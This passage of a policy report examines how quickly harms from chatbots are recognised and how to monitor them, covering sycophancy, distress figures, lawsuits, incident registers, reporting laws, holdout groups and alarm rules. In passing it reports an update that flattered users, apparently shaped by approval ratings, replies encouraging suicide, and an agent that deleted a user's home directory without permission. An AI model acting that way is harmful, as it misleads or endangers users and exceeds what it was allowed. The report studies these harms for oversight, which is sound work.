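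Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and released the update. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The trial users' approval was therefore weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that clicks were a poor guide to which YouTube videos people valued.

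Detection took only days because the change was abrupt, reached everyone at once and was visible in ordinary replies. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year before. If it had spread the same shift across all five, users would have had no sudden difference to complain about. OpenAI corrected the model's behaviour quickly, but no one established whether the update hurt people in the days it was live.

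### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on how many of its users show signs of serious distress. The estimates appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, if 800 million use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
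| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The conversion to numbers of people comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The message shares use slightly different criteria from the user shares, since the suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs.

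OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition, and a detector is right 99% of the time for both ill and healthy people. Among a million people, it will correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are healthy. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged have the condition, so an estimate based on the flags would be about 100 times too high. Missed cases would push the estimate down instead. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates, so outsiders cannot tell which problem is larger.

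A weekly share also doesn't determine how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users show signs of suicidal planning every week, to 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%, if they are different people each week.

OpenAI's estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill, so they do not count as a first measurement of harm. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because of the crisis, and OpenAI gave no comparison with similar people who don't use one. OpenAI also compared versions of its model and reported that the newer one gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that broke its guidelines. That comparison measures how well the chatbot follows the company's own rules, and the clinicians who rated replies against those rules agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

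OpenAI published its figures two years after ChatGPT's mass adoption, which was early compared with Facebook, whose 2017 acknowledgement about passive reading came nine years after its own mass adoption.

### The five dates for chatbots

Companion chatbots have no clear date of mass adoption. Ortutay cites a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, an American children's media group, which found that more than 70% of US teenagers had turned to AI for companionship and half used AI companions regularly. Both figures are well above a quarter of the teenagers in one country, so 2025 is the latest reasonable date of mass adoption to use for a harm to American minors.

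| | Companion chatbots and minors | ChatGPT and suicidal users | ChatGPT and emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass adoption | by 2025, among US teenagers | 2023 | 2023 |
| First public warning | 2023 | by 2025 | by 2025 |
| First measurement | – | – | 2025, no effect of chatbot type found |
| Official recognition | 2023, in Italy | 2026, in Florida's suit | 2026, in eight states' suits |
| Corrective action | 2023 in Italy, 2025 at Character.AI | 2025 | 2025 |
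| Evidence delay | – | – | 2 years |
| Recognition delay | zero or negative | 3 years | 3 years |

This report counts a state's lawsuit as recognition for the same reason it counted the US housing department's 2018 complaint against Facebook. A lawsuit is weaker recognition than a ruling, and the recognition of emotional reliance rests on one allegation among many.

The recognition delay was 15 years for Facebook's effect on adolescents' mental health and 16 years for YouTube's extremist recommendations, so the chatbot figures look like a great improvement. The most concrete of several possible explanations is that a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript. The Belgian widow found her husband's chat history after his death, and Garcia found her son's. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia"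 and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. A parent who looks through a dead child's Instagram account sees posts by many people and cannot easily tell which ones the app showed the child, or when.

Rare harms also become noticeable sooner when a product has more users. If a harm affects one user in a million each year, a product with a million users will produce about one case a year, and one with 100 million will produce about a hundred. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

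The social media cases also gave states lawyers who, by 2026, knew how to argue that a technology company had misled parents. Newsroom America traces the OpenAI suits to the approach that won $942 million from Meta in New Mexico. States first sued Meta over teenagers' mental health in 2023, 15 years after Facebook's mass adoption, but sued OpenAI three years after ChatGPT's. So far, nine attorneys general have sued OpenAI, nearly all of them Republicans, compared with 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation.

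A chatbot also writes its own replies. A company that shows users other people's posts can invoke Section 230, but this defence is harder to make for text its own software composed. Courts have not yet settled how far chatbot companies are liable, but this difference probably encouraged people to sue.

### Whether recognition has become faster

Three years after mass adoption is too early to compare average delays, because harms that take longer to recognize are not yet in the record. It is fairer to compare chatbots with the older products at the same age. In 2011, three years after Facebook reached mass adoption, this table would have shown one recognized harm for Facebook, apps' access to friends' data, with a delay of one year. Recognition would have looked very fast. But authorities took 10 to 15 years to recognize four other harms at Facebook, and they still have not recognized the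 skewed delivery of education ads.

Authorities recognized two of the ten earlier digital harms within three years of mass adoption, those involving friends' data and the violence in Myanmar. People could see both harms directly, as they can most of the chatbot harms recognized so far, such as a sexual message to a child or a reply that encourages suicide. By this comparison, chatbots fit the earlier pattern for visible harms, so their record can be explained without assuming that institutions have improved.

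The closest comparison suggests that harms are being recognized somewhat sooner. Teenagers' suicides linked to social media were also identifiable events, but a British coroner did not rule on Molly Russell's death until 2022, nine years after Instagram reached 100 million users. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, especially since transcripts made the chatbot case easier to investigate.

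A harm spread across many users can be hard to detect even when it causes deaths. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, that is 90,000 deaths a year, or about 1,700 a week, even if the chatbot has no effect. Some of those people will have talked to it about their despair, and some of the transcripts will look damning. If the chatbot raised the rate by 20%, it would cause 18,000 more deaths a year, of which a few dozen might lead to lawsuits. If it lowered the rate by 20%, it would prevent 18,000 deaths, but the lawsuits could look much the same, because they would come only from the deaths that still happened. Transcripts can show that a reply was dangerous, but finding out whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent requires comparing suicide rates.

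### Harms that build up slowly

Emotional dependence, a narrower outlook and lost skills would leave less evidence than a death. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, the chatbot keeps confirming the person's account and learns which explanations they respond to well, until they find it harder to consider alternatives. Unlike in the Belgian case, a journalist would have no alarming sentences to quote.

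Li and colleagues call the resulting blind spot "trajectory neglect", meaning that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they look for catastrophes or single bad replies. They argue that such harms stay hidden partly because a slow change in someone's confidence produces nothing that others can inspect. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a person who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they are lonely. Researchers must also decide in advance which outcome to track, for how long and against what baseline, whereas a test of single replies has an obvious target.

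Li and colleagues also suspect that chatbots could influence people more closely than feeds do. A feed can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new argument to answer the objection a user has just raised. It may remember what the user disclosed last month, and the same assistant may advise on work, marriage and shopping. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and offer no new data. Their argument has a weakness, which they partly concede, because the difficulty of seeing a harm is no evidence that it exists, and people said similar things about radio. As a safeguard, they would require anyone who alleges a slow harm to first specify the bad outcome, because useful advice also changes people.

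Experiments on chatbot use have begun, but they are short:

| Study | Length | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | companions brought momentary relief from loneliness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | sycophantic replies affected where people sought advice and how satisfying they found real-world contact |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | no significant effect of the assigned type of chatbot or conversation |

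Li and colleagues summarize all three. The first two results may both be right. A chatbot could make people feel less lonely after each session but, over several weeks, make friends seem like harder work. A one-week study would then record only the benefit.

In the longest of the three studies, Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to have different types of conversation with it. Those who chose to use it more reported worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so lonelier people may simply have talked to it more. The small Facebook studies of 2013 had the same ambiguity.

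The lack of a significant effect is not very reassuring either. With three groups of about 327 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.22 standard deviations or more, unless earlier answers from the same people improved the precision. Giving up Facebook for six weeks changed people's mood by only 0.06 standard deviations. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the study compared kinds of use and could not have found a harm that all of them share.

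The first randomized evidence on chatbots arrived two years after mass adoption, compared with five years for the first small studies of Facebook and mood. Stronger evidence is unlikely to follow as quickly. ChatGPT's models change several times a year, so a two-year study would cover many versions. ChatGPT also spread too fast for researchers to compare groups with and without it, as they did with American colleges when Facebook was spreading.

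OpenAI knows more than outsiders, but it has so far focused mainly on acute danger. In May 2026 it described its work on recognizing risks that become clear only over time, and limited that work to self-harm and harm to others. If emotional dependence on chatbots followed the same timetable as Facebook and adolescent mental health, the first strong study would appear in 2037 and a public-health warning in 2038. Companies could bring those dates forward by randomly assigning users to chatbots that behave differently and comparing the groups over months, which they can already do for any update.

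## How to monitor widely used AI for early signs of harm

The earlier delays had different causes, and a tool that removes one cause can leave the others in place. An incident register, for example, won't help detect a harm that produces no incidents.

| Cause of delay | Earlier example | Tool that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody connected scattered cases | arrest ads beside Black names | incident registers, scanning of social media |
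| The company held the records | skewed delivery of job ads | published company figures, legal access to data |
| Nobody without the product was left to compare | ranked feeds | holdout groups, staggered releases |
| The harm may have built up slowly | teenagers' mental health | studies that follow the same users for years |
| Nobody with authority acted on warnings | Myanmar | a named person or body responsible for each alarm |

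### Incident registers

An incident register gathers reports of separate events so that people can notice similar ones. The AI Incident Database is one of the largest. Its founders modeled it on aviation because shared crash records helped make flying safer. Members of the public submit press reports, and editors group those about the same event.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Of these, 48 (5%) included an official response, such as a statement from the company involved. Official investigators examine plane crashes, but most AI incidents have only news coverage, which rarely explains what went wrong inside the system. One exception was a fatal self-driving car crash, on which transport investigators published detailed reports. A researcher used the public record of that crash to identify 24 sources of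 risk.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to find AI incidents in news stories. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor had collected more than 17,000 incidents by 2026, compared with about 1,600 in the AI Incident Database. The totals differ tenfold because the two registers collect cases differently, so neither measures how much harm AI does. Automatic collection also makes mistakes. For example, the OECD's entry on the Belgian man's suicide names two different models as the chatbot involved.

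Both registers are cheap, and they let a reporter or lawyer with one strange case find others like it. But they depend on journalists, so they usually record a harm after someone has publicly warned about it. They also miss anything that never becomes news, which includes nearly all diffuse harm.

The public registries that Orben and Matias propose would let people report harms without going through a journalist. Consumer Reports traces Orben and Matias's "bad if true" list to chemicals regulation, where Greenpeace and the industry have both supported priority lists of possible hazards. Asking the public is useful because, as Consumer Reports notes, digital products behave differently for each user, so laboratory tests and general surveys can miss harm to a small group. But the registries would collect many unverified reports that somebody has to read, and they would still miss most diffuse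 harms.

### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Some companies now have a legal duty to report incidents, but it covers few of the harms that took longest to recognize.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | California, frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health | serious incidents | critical safety incidents |
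| Who receives the report | a national authority or the EU's AI Office | the AI Office | the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | depends on severity | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Position in December 2026 | postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | in force | in force |

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists incident reporting among the postponed duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on sale by December 2027 will have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged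 and never have to report an incident with it, unless public authorities use it.

General chatbots mostly fall under a separate duty. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to Freshfields. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July changes did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

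Signing the code is optional, and companies may show in other ways that they comply. Those that sign must update the authorities every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). They must also search news stories, research papers and incident databases for cases involving their models, and give users a way to report incidents. The duty to search is valuable because signatories can't stay unaware of a harm by not looking for it.

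The July changes also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of those that are part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both conditions. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text, which lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order access to its systems. The office can also order a company to keep the data needed to judge its compliance. A similar power, used in time, could have preserved records of YouTube's recommendations from before 2019. But the office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so independent researchers would not automatically benefit.

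California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths from certain causes or more than $1 billion in damage (CalMatters, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that companies must also report deaths and injuries that follow when someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. Companies would probably not have to report a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and they would not have to report a small rise in depression across millions of users.

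Anyone may submit a report through the state's online portal. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that does not name the models.

New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI that cover incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may go further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

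These laws will produce information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Rishi Bommasani's group at Stanford found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters. But incident reporting applies only after an event, and the longest delays on record were for harms with no distinct event to report. California's law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their own risk assessments, even if no incident has occurred. These requirements concern catastrophes, so they would not reveal a diffuse harm either.

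### Scanning social media

People often complain online long before they complain to a regulator. Rowe and colleagues, at Google and the University of Edinburgh, built software that searches these complaints for signs of harm. They applied it to Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, as follows:

1. They labelled a few hundred posts by hand and used them to refine the instructions to a language model, which had to decide whether a post described harm from AI.
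2. They ran the model on a sample of posts from all active forums and chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm.
3. They collected 5.7 million posts from these forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model marked 575,000 as being about AI harm.
4. The model recorded six details of each post, including who was harmed and how serious the writer thought it was, and wrote a short summary.
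5. It extracted 1.6 million short phrases from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", and merged those with similar meanings until 43,000 remained. It then sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.
6. Finally, it assigned each post to one or more categories, so that the researchers could count posts by week and month.

The researchers did not list harms in advance, so their categories could include ones that experts had not thought of. The categories fully covered 13 of the 24 AI risks on a well-known MIT list, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power. They also included harms missing from the MIT list, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion.

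About 8,500 posts expressed this grief. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it permanently retired GPT-4o. Posts about AI agents that act without permission rose steeply in early 2026. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI, many from people whose employers had adopted it too early, grew steadily throughout.

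Rowe and colleagues say that product changes showed up in the data within days, based on when people posted. The researchers analysed the posts later and built the categories from all 18 months at once, so they have not shown that anyone watching in August 2025 would have noticed a new kind of harm that month. In this case OpenAI also knew when it had withdrawn the model. A better test would run the software each week and record when it first produces a new category.

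The researchers also report that the model found 97% of the real cases, which is almost certainly too high. They checked 50 posts that the model had marked as harm and 50 that it had rejected, and report that it was right about 70% of the posts it marked. These figures imply that 35 of the 50 marked posts were correct and one of the 50 rejected posts was a mistake. But the model rejected far more posts than it marked. If one in 50 of the 5.1 million rejected posts was a mistake, it missed about 100,000 real cases and correctly marked about 400,000, so it found closer to 80%. One mistake is too few for a reliable estimate.

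Scanning Reddit is fast and cheap, and it can pick up harm to people who do not use the product, such as someone whose picture a stranger has turned into a fake nude. But it misses harm that people don't notice or don't blame on AI. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, and the researchers did not systematically test the software in languages other than English. A tool that worked only in English would have missed the threats on Facebook in Myanmar, which were in Burmese.

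### What companies can count themselves

A company that runs a chatbot usually stores the conversations, so it can count signs of harm in them without staff reading people's messages. Software summarizes each conversation, leaves out names and other identifying details, and groups similar summaries. Staff see only groups that contain some minimum number of people. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024.

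The minimum group size protects privacy but can hide rare harms. If staff see only groups of at least 1,000 people, they will miss a new problem that affects 200. Even if no human reads the chats, monitoring may make people afraid to ask for help, which would itself be a harm. One Reddit user told a chatbot about intrusive thoughts, then deleted the history and the account, but was still "terrified" that the police would see the chats.

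Companies can publish the share of messages or users that show a problem, as OpenAI did for signs of suicidal planning and emotional attachment, but these shares are easy to misread. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Facebook's report that 0.08% of content views broke its rules on bullying and harassment with a survey in which 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had been bullied in the past week.

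Lubin and colleagues present the two figures as a mismatch, but the figures have different units and could both be right. If each view has a 0.08% chance of showing bullying, a teenager who views 146 posts in a week has an 11% chance of seeing at least one bullying post. This calculation does not settle which figure is better, because seeing a bullying post is different from being its target. But it does show that a company can report a very small number for a common experience.

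Company figures also miss harmful content that the company's rules allow. When Instagram surveyed its users, 21% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had seen content in the past week that made them feel worse about themselves, and much of that content presumably broke no rule. Lubin and colleagues recommend regular surveys alongside the company's counts, partly because regulators and charities can run them without the company's help. For chatbots, a company could publish three numbers each quarter: the share of messages with a problem, the share of users who encountered one, and the share of surveyed users who said the chatbot had left them worse off. The company would have to keep its method the same, because otherwise a change in the figures might only reflect a change in its detector.

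### Holdout groups and staggered releases

Counting cases of distress among chatbot users cannot show whether the chatbot caused them. That requires a comparison group, and for most widely used products only the company can still create one. Companies already test new features on random groups of users, but they usually end a test within weeks and then release the feature to everyone.

A company can extend the test with a holdout group. Suppose OpenAI kept a random 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or 9 million people, on a version without a new feature for a year. If they answered survey invitations at the rate Meta's users did in 2020, fewer than two in a thousand, about 15,000 would respond. That is more than three times the number needed to detect an effect on mood as small as that of giving up Facebook. The full group would be large enough to detect a 20% change in suicides within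 about six months, if the company could lawfully match its users to death records.

A holdout works best for a single feature, such as memory of past conversations or a more human voice. Keeping people off chatbots is impractical because they can use a competitor's. Keeping them on an old model for years is also difficult because companies replace models several times a year. The grief over losing GPT-4o suggests that some users would volunteer, but they would not be a random sample, so their results would be harder to interpret.

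Withholding a feature from individual users for comparison misses harm that spreads through friends. A staggered release can capture that harm if whole cities or countries receive the feature at different times. The company should choose the order at random, unlike Facebook, which began with selective colleges. The gap between releases also has to be long enough for harm to appear, since a two-week delay can show only the effects that occur within two weeks.

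The main drawback of a holdout is that some people wait longer for something useful. If a feature helps most users, a 1% holdout denies the benefit to 9 million people, and the company loses the income they would have brought. A company that delays alone may also lose customers to competitors that don't, which is a reason to require holdouts at all large companies. Neither the EU's reporting rules nor California's require one. Users may also object, as they did when Facebook's experiment on emotions became public in 2014, though keeping people on an older version is easier to defend than changing what they see to test whether it alters their mood. A company should end a holdout early if the new version turns out to be clearly safer.

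### Following the same people for years

Some harms may take years to appear, so a one-year holdout would miss them. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, heart disease and early death partly by following tens of thousands of people for many years and recording how much they smoked. Lubin and colleagues explain that this method is hard to apply to social media because each person's feed is different and researchers cannot see it, whereas cigarettes are much the same for everyone.

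Chatbot use is relatively easy to measure, because participants can often download the full record of their conversations and give it to researchers. A study could recruit 11-year-olds now, before most of them use chatbots heavily, and ask them the same questions every year about friends, schoolwork and mood. It would need to recruit many children to allow for dropouts. If 20,000 joined and 10% of those remaining left each year, about 11,800 would be left after five years. The children who leave may also be the ones doing worst.

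A cheaper option is to add questions about chatbots to existing government surveys. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention regularly surveys teenagers about sex, drugs and mental health, but it has asked about social media only sporadically, according to Lubin and colleagues. These surveys sample different people each time, so they can show a trend but not what happened to a particular child.

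Following people over time creates records that researchers can later use to answer questions nobody has thought of yet, just as economists studied Facebook using the college health survey, which had already existed for years. This method is slow, and it can't settle on its own whether chatbots make children lonely, since lonely children may choose to use them more.

### Access by court order

European researchers can apply for platforms' internal data under Article 40, but in the United States going through the courts may be quicker. Lubin and colleagues propose that when a company loses or settles a case over harm, the court should order it to share data and run experiments to determine whether the harm is falling, especially among the people most at risk.

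They draw on the cases against the tobacco, opioid and e-cigarette industries. Tobacco companies settled with 46 states and accepted marketing limits similar to ones that courts had struck down as state laws. A settlement can therefore secure limits that a legislature cannot impose. This matters for technology companies because American courts have temporarily blocked several state laws on social media, including one that required companies to assess privacy risks to children.

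Court orders have drawbacks. Lawyers for the two sides write the terms, usually without help from independent experts or the public. Critics blame one opioid settlement for making it harder to get the medicines that treat addiction. A court also acts only after people have sued, so its order comes too late to give the first warning of the harm in the case, though it could give early warning of the next one. The nine states suing OpenAI could ask for holdout groups and open data as part of any settlement.

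### An alarm rule with numbers

The figures from all these tools go up and down by chance, so people need a rule for deciding when a rise is real. One such rule, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), adds up small excesses over several weeks. Statisticians developed it in the 1950s to detect faults in factory production.

Suppose a register receives an average of 10 reports a week about a chatbot encouraging self-harm, and the aim is to catch a rise to 15. Each week,

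new total = old total + reports this week − 12.3

and if the result is below zero, the total returns to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 13. The 12.3 comes from (15 − 10) ÷ ln(15 ÷ 10). A week with more reports than that is better explained by an average of 15, and a week with fewer by an average of 10.

In this example the true rate rises to 15 at the start of week 3:

| Week | Reports | Reports − 12.3 | Running total |
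|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 17 | +4.7 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 13 | +0.7 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 15 | +2.7 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 16 | +3.7 | 13.5, alarm |

No single week looks alarming, because even when the average is 10 reports a week, a week with 17 or more comes about once every nine months. The rule works because five fairly high weeks in a row are much less likely than one. When the true average is 15, the running total grows by about 2.7 a week, so it reaches 13 after about five weeks.

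The price is false alarms, which happen when chance alone pushes the total to 13. How often they occur depends on where the alarm is set:

| Rule | Average time to catch a rise to 15 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Running total, alarm at 8 | 3 to 4 weeks | about 2.5 years |
| Running total, alarm at 13 | about 5 weeks | about 19 years |
| Any single week with 20 or more reports | 8 weeks | about 5.5 years |

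The running total with an alarm at 13 is better than the single-week rule on both counts. It gives one false alarm in 19 years for a single figure, but a regulator that tracked the 47 subcategories from the Reddit study for each of 20 products would have 940 running totals and about one false alarm a week. Raising the threshold to 20 would cut false alarms to about three a year but delay the detection of a real rise by two or three weeks. For a harm that kills, earlier detection is probably worth the extra work of checking more false alarms.

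News coverage causes another kind of false alarm. Suppose a newspaper story doubles the share of affected people who report what happened, so reports rise from 10 a week to 20. The total then grows by 7.7 a week and passes 13 in the second week, though nobody is at greater risk. Investigators can check when the reported events happened, because a real increase in harm will produce mostly reports of recent events, while many of the reports prompted by a story will describe older ones.

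Growth in users can mislead in the same way. If a chatbot's user base grows by 50%, reports will rise from 10 to 15 even if the risk to each user is unchanged. The rule should therefore use reports per million users, which usually only the company can supply. A new product has no normal level of reports to compare with, so for its first months the best baseline is a similar product or places where the new one has not yet launched.

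The rule cannot detect a harm that nobody reports. But it works on any figure that is measured regularly, including the difference in mood between a holdout group and everyone else, so it could also be used to look for diffuse harm if companies kept holdout groups.

### Who acts on an alarm

Earlier detection would have made little difference in Myanmar, because Facebook received warnings years before the army's campaign. The company needed someone responsible for acting on them, with the power to hire moderators or change the rules.

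In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its chatbot flatter users. The staff who saw the problem after the release were able to restore the old version. Expert testers had given a warning before the release, when it would have been easier to act on, but they lacked the power to halt the release.

Drug regulators avoid this gap because the agency that receives reports of side effects can also change a drug's label or withdraw the drug. The EU's AI Office comes closest to this arrangement for AI. It will receive reports about the systems it supervises and can investigate them, and it can restrict or withdraw a system after notifying the national authority. But most of the reporting rules for high-risk systems will not apply for at least another year.

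In the United States, it is less clear who is responsible for acting on reports of harm. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could act on many of the problems that a reporting system uncovers, and that a review of their powers would show where new ones are needed. For chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission might handle misleading claims about safety, and state health departments might handle a rise in suicides. Reports will not reach the right agency unless somebody has the job of forwarding them.

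A company or regulator can settle most of how it will respond to signs of harm before a product is released. The plan should name who receives each alarm, set a deadline for a decision, and state what happens if the deadline is missed. A sensible default is a limited test of the kind Orben and Matias propose, which switches off the suspect feature for a random share of users.

California's law has no such default. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't have to. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of a report as unclear. Like the groups in Myanmar who emailed Facebook, a parent who reports a dangerous chatbot through the portal may therefore have no way of knowing whether anyone will read the message or have the power to act on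 it.
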